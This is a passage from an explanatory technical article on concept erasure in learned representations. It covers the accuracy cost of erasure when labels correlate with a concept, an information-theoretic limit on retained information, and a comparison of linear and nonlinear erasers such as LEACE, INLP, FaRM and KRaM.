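How much an eraser reduces task accuracy also depends on how strongly the task label correlates with the concept. Akbari and colleagues varied this correlation in a set of tweets. At the 80% setting, for example, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English. The table shows sentiment accuracy at different stages of erasure.

| Probe accuracy on dialect | 50% setting | 60% setting | 70% setting | 80% setting |
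|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

Erasure lowered performance by less than one point when dialect and sentiment were not linked, but by more than 14 points at the 80% setting. Akbari and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the skewed sample, which gives a biased estimate of how strongly the vectors depend on dialect. But any eraser would lose some performance on data where the label and the concept are truly linked.

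Suppose that a balanced binary task label Y agrees with a balanced binary concept Z 80% of the time. A prediction of Y that is independent of Z can then be at most 70% accurate. Copying Z would give 80% accuracy, but that prediction would not be independent of Z.

As in the earlier surgeon example, 80% of one group and 20% of the other have the positive label. If a classifier predicts this label equally often for both groups, its error rates on the two groups must add up to at least the 60-point gap, so they average at least 30%.

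*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves a lower bound of this kind on the joint error of the two groups. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out that at least one group must therefore have an error rate of at least half the gap. The bound applies only to populations in which the label and the concept are linked, so an eraser fitted on skewed data may do better on balanced data.

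A classifier can reach 70% only if the representation contains enough other information about Y. With perfect information, it could label everyone with Z = 1 correctly. In the other group, it could give the positive label to everyone with Y = 1 and to three quarters of the rest. Both groups would then receive the positive label 80% of the time, with 100% accuracy in the first group and 40% in the second.

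The opposite extreme is a representation that predicts Y only through Z. If an independent prediction gives the positive label to a share s of each group, it is then correct with probability

½[0.8s + 0.2(1 − s)] + ½[0.2s + 0.8(1 − s)] = ½.

Complete erasure therefore reduces accuracy from 80% to 50% in this case. The ceiling is at most 70%, and it is lower if most of the representation's information about the task comes from the concept.

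Akbari and colleagues found that erasing gender from the vectors of a more capable model, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter chat model, only slightly reduced accuracy in predicting occupation when the eraser used the occupation labels. They suggest that the trade-off between erasing gender and predicting occupation reflects what a particular model has learned, and not necessarily a real-world link between the two. A better representation can bring a classifier closer to the maximum possible accuracy but cannot raise that maximum.

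### The limit on retained information

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives a limit that does not refer to any task. It asks how much information about the original vector X an eraser can keep if its output r(X) contains none about the concept. The eraser sees only X, not the label. The paper also assumes that X and Z take finitely many values, that no vector occurs in more than one class and that there are more possible vectors than classes. The limit is

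I(r(X); X) ≤ H(X | Z).

The proof uses the chain rule for mutual information:

I(r(X); X) + I(r(X); Z | X) = I(r(X); Z) + I(r(X); X | Z).

The second term on the left is zero because the eraser's output depends on Z only through X. The first term on the right is zero because the erasure is perfect. This leaves I(r(X); X) = I(r(X); X | Z), which cannot exceed H(X | Z).

An eraser must therefore remove at least H(X) − H(X | Z) bits, which is the information X contains about Z. For a balanced binary concept, this is at most one bit. If x takes the values −3, −1, 1 and 3 equally often and the class depends on |x|, H(X) is two bits. The sign function removes all information about the class and keeps one bit, so it loses only the minimum.

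The paper gives a method for reaching the limit whenever the classes have the same list of probabilities. The method maps each vector in one class and an equally likely vector in the other to the same output. If the probabilities differ, it maps some vectors to a randomly chosen output, which still hides the concept but loses more information. On small synthetic datasets with matching probabilities, this eraser reached the limit. LEACE and INLP kept much of the other information but leaked the concept. FaRM and KRaM hid the concept but lost most of the other information.

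The loss of one bit is hard to compare with the 14 to 29 points of accuracy lost to erasure on the biographies, because mutual information measures how many distinctions remain, regardless of their meaning. With 7,500 male-biased and 7,500 female-biased words, all equally likely, any pairing of the two lists reaches the limit of one bit lost. Giving "captain" the same vector as "lipstick" keeps as many bits as pairing it with a related word, but a classifier that relies on the words' meanings would do much worse.

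The recipe also requires the probability of each vector within each class. For GloVe and for text vectors from OpenAI, the paper estimated these probabilities from samples. With these estimates, its eraser leaked less than the alternatives but was no longer guaranteed to erase the concept perfectly.

### Choosing between linear and nonlinear erasers

The need for nonlinear erasure depends on who might try to recover the concept. LEACE's guarantee is exact but covers only linear probes. On the biographies, it gives almost no protection against someone who can train an MLP, because erasure lowered the MLP's accuracy at predicting gender by less than one point.

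An argument for linear erasure is that it changes much less. *LEACE* proves that its edit is the smallest possible one and notes that, for the oracle version, this holds for every distance measure based on an inner product. On GloVe, Saillenfest and Lemberger measured what share of each word's neighbours, defined as the nearest half of the dataset, stayed the same after erasure. Random vectors would preserve 50%. LEACE preserved 94%, but an MLP still predicted gender with 96.3% accuracy. LEACE followed by density matching with 125 dimensions preserved 76% and reduced gender accuracy to 51.8%, while KRaM preserved 62% and reduced it to 53.7%.

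The reply is strongest for experiments that pass the edited vectors back into the network. The later layers were trained on vectors of the original size and form, and LEACE changes those vectors little. Obliviator maps the vectors into a different space. At one stage on the biographies, its output had only three entries, so the rest of BERT could not use it without retraining. Density matching keeps the original space, but deleting hundreds of dimensions from BERT's vectors could do the same general damage as INLP.

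Linear erasure is also easier to verify than nonlinear erasure. Anyone can check that LEACE has made the class means equal on the data used to fit it. Equal class distributions would give a much stronger guarantee, but nobody can verify them from a sample of vectors with hundreds of entries. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* proves that a representation is guarded against nonlinear predictors if training makes it independent of the concept, but doesn't establish that training achieves this in practice. Akbari and colleagues describe a closed-form guarantee for the best nonlinear erasure as an open problem.

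For vectors to be published or shared, these arguments favour a nonlinear eraser tested with several strong probes, provided the loss of task accuracy is acceptable. The user can keep the linear guarantee by fitting LEACE to the output of any nonlinear eraser, which makes the class means equal on the fitting data without adding information about the concept.
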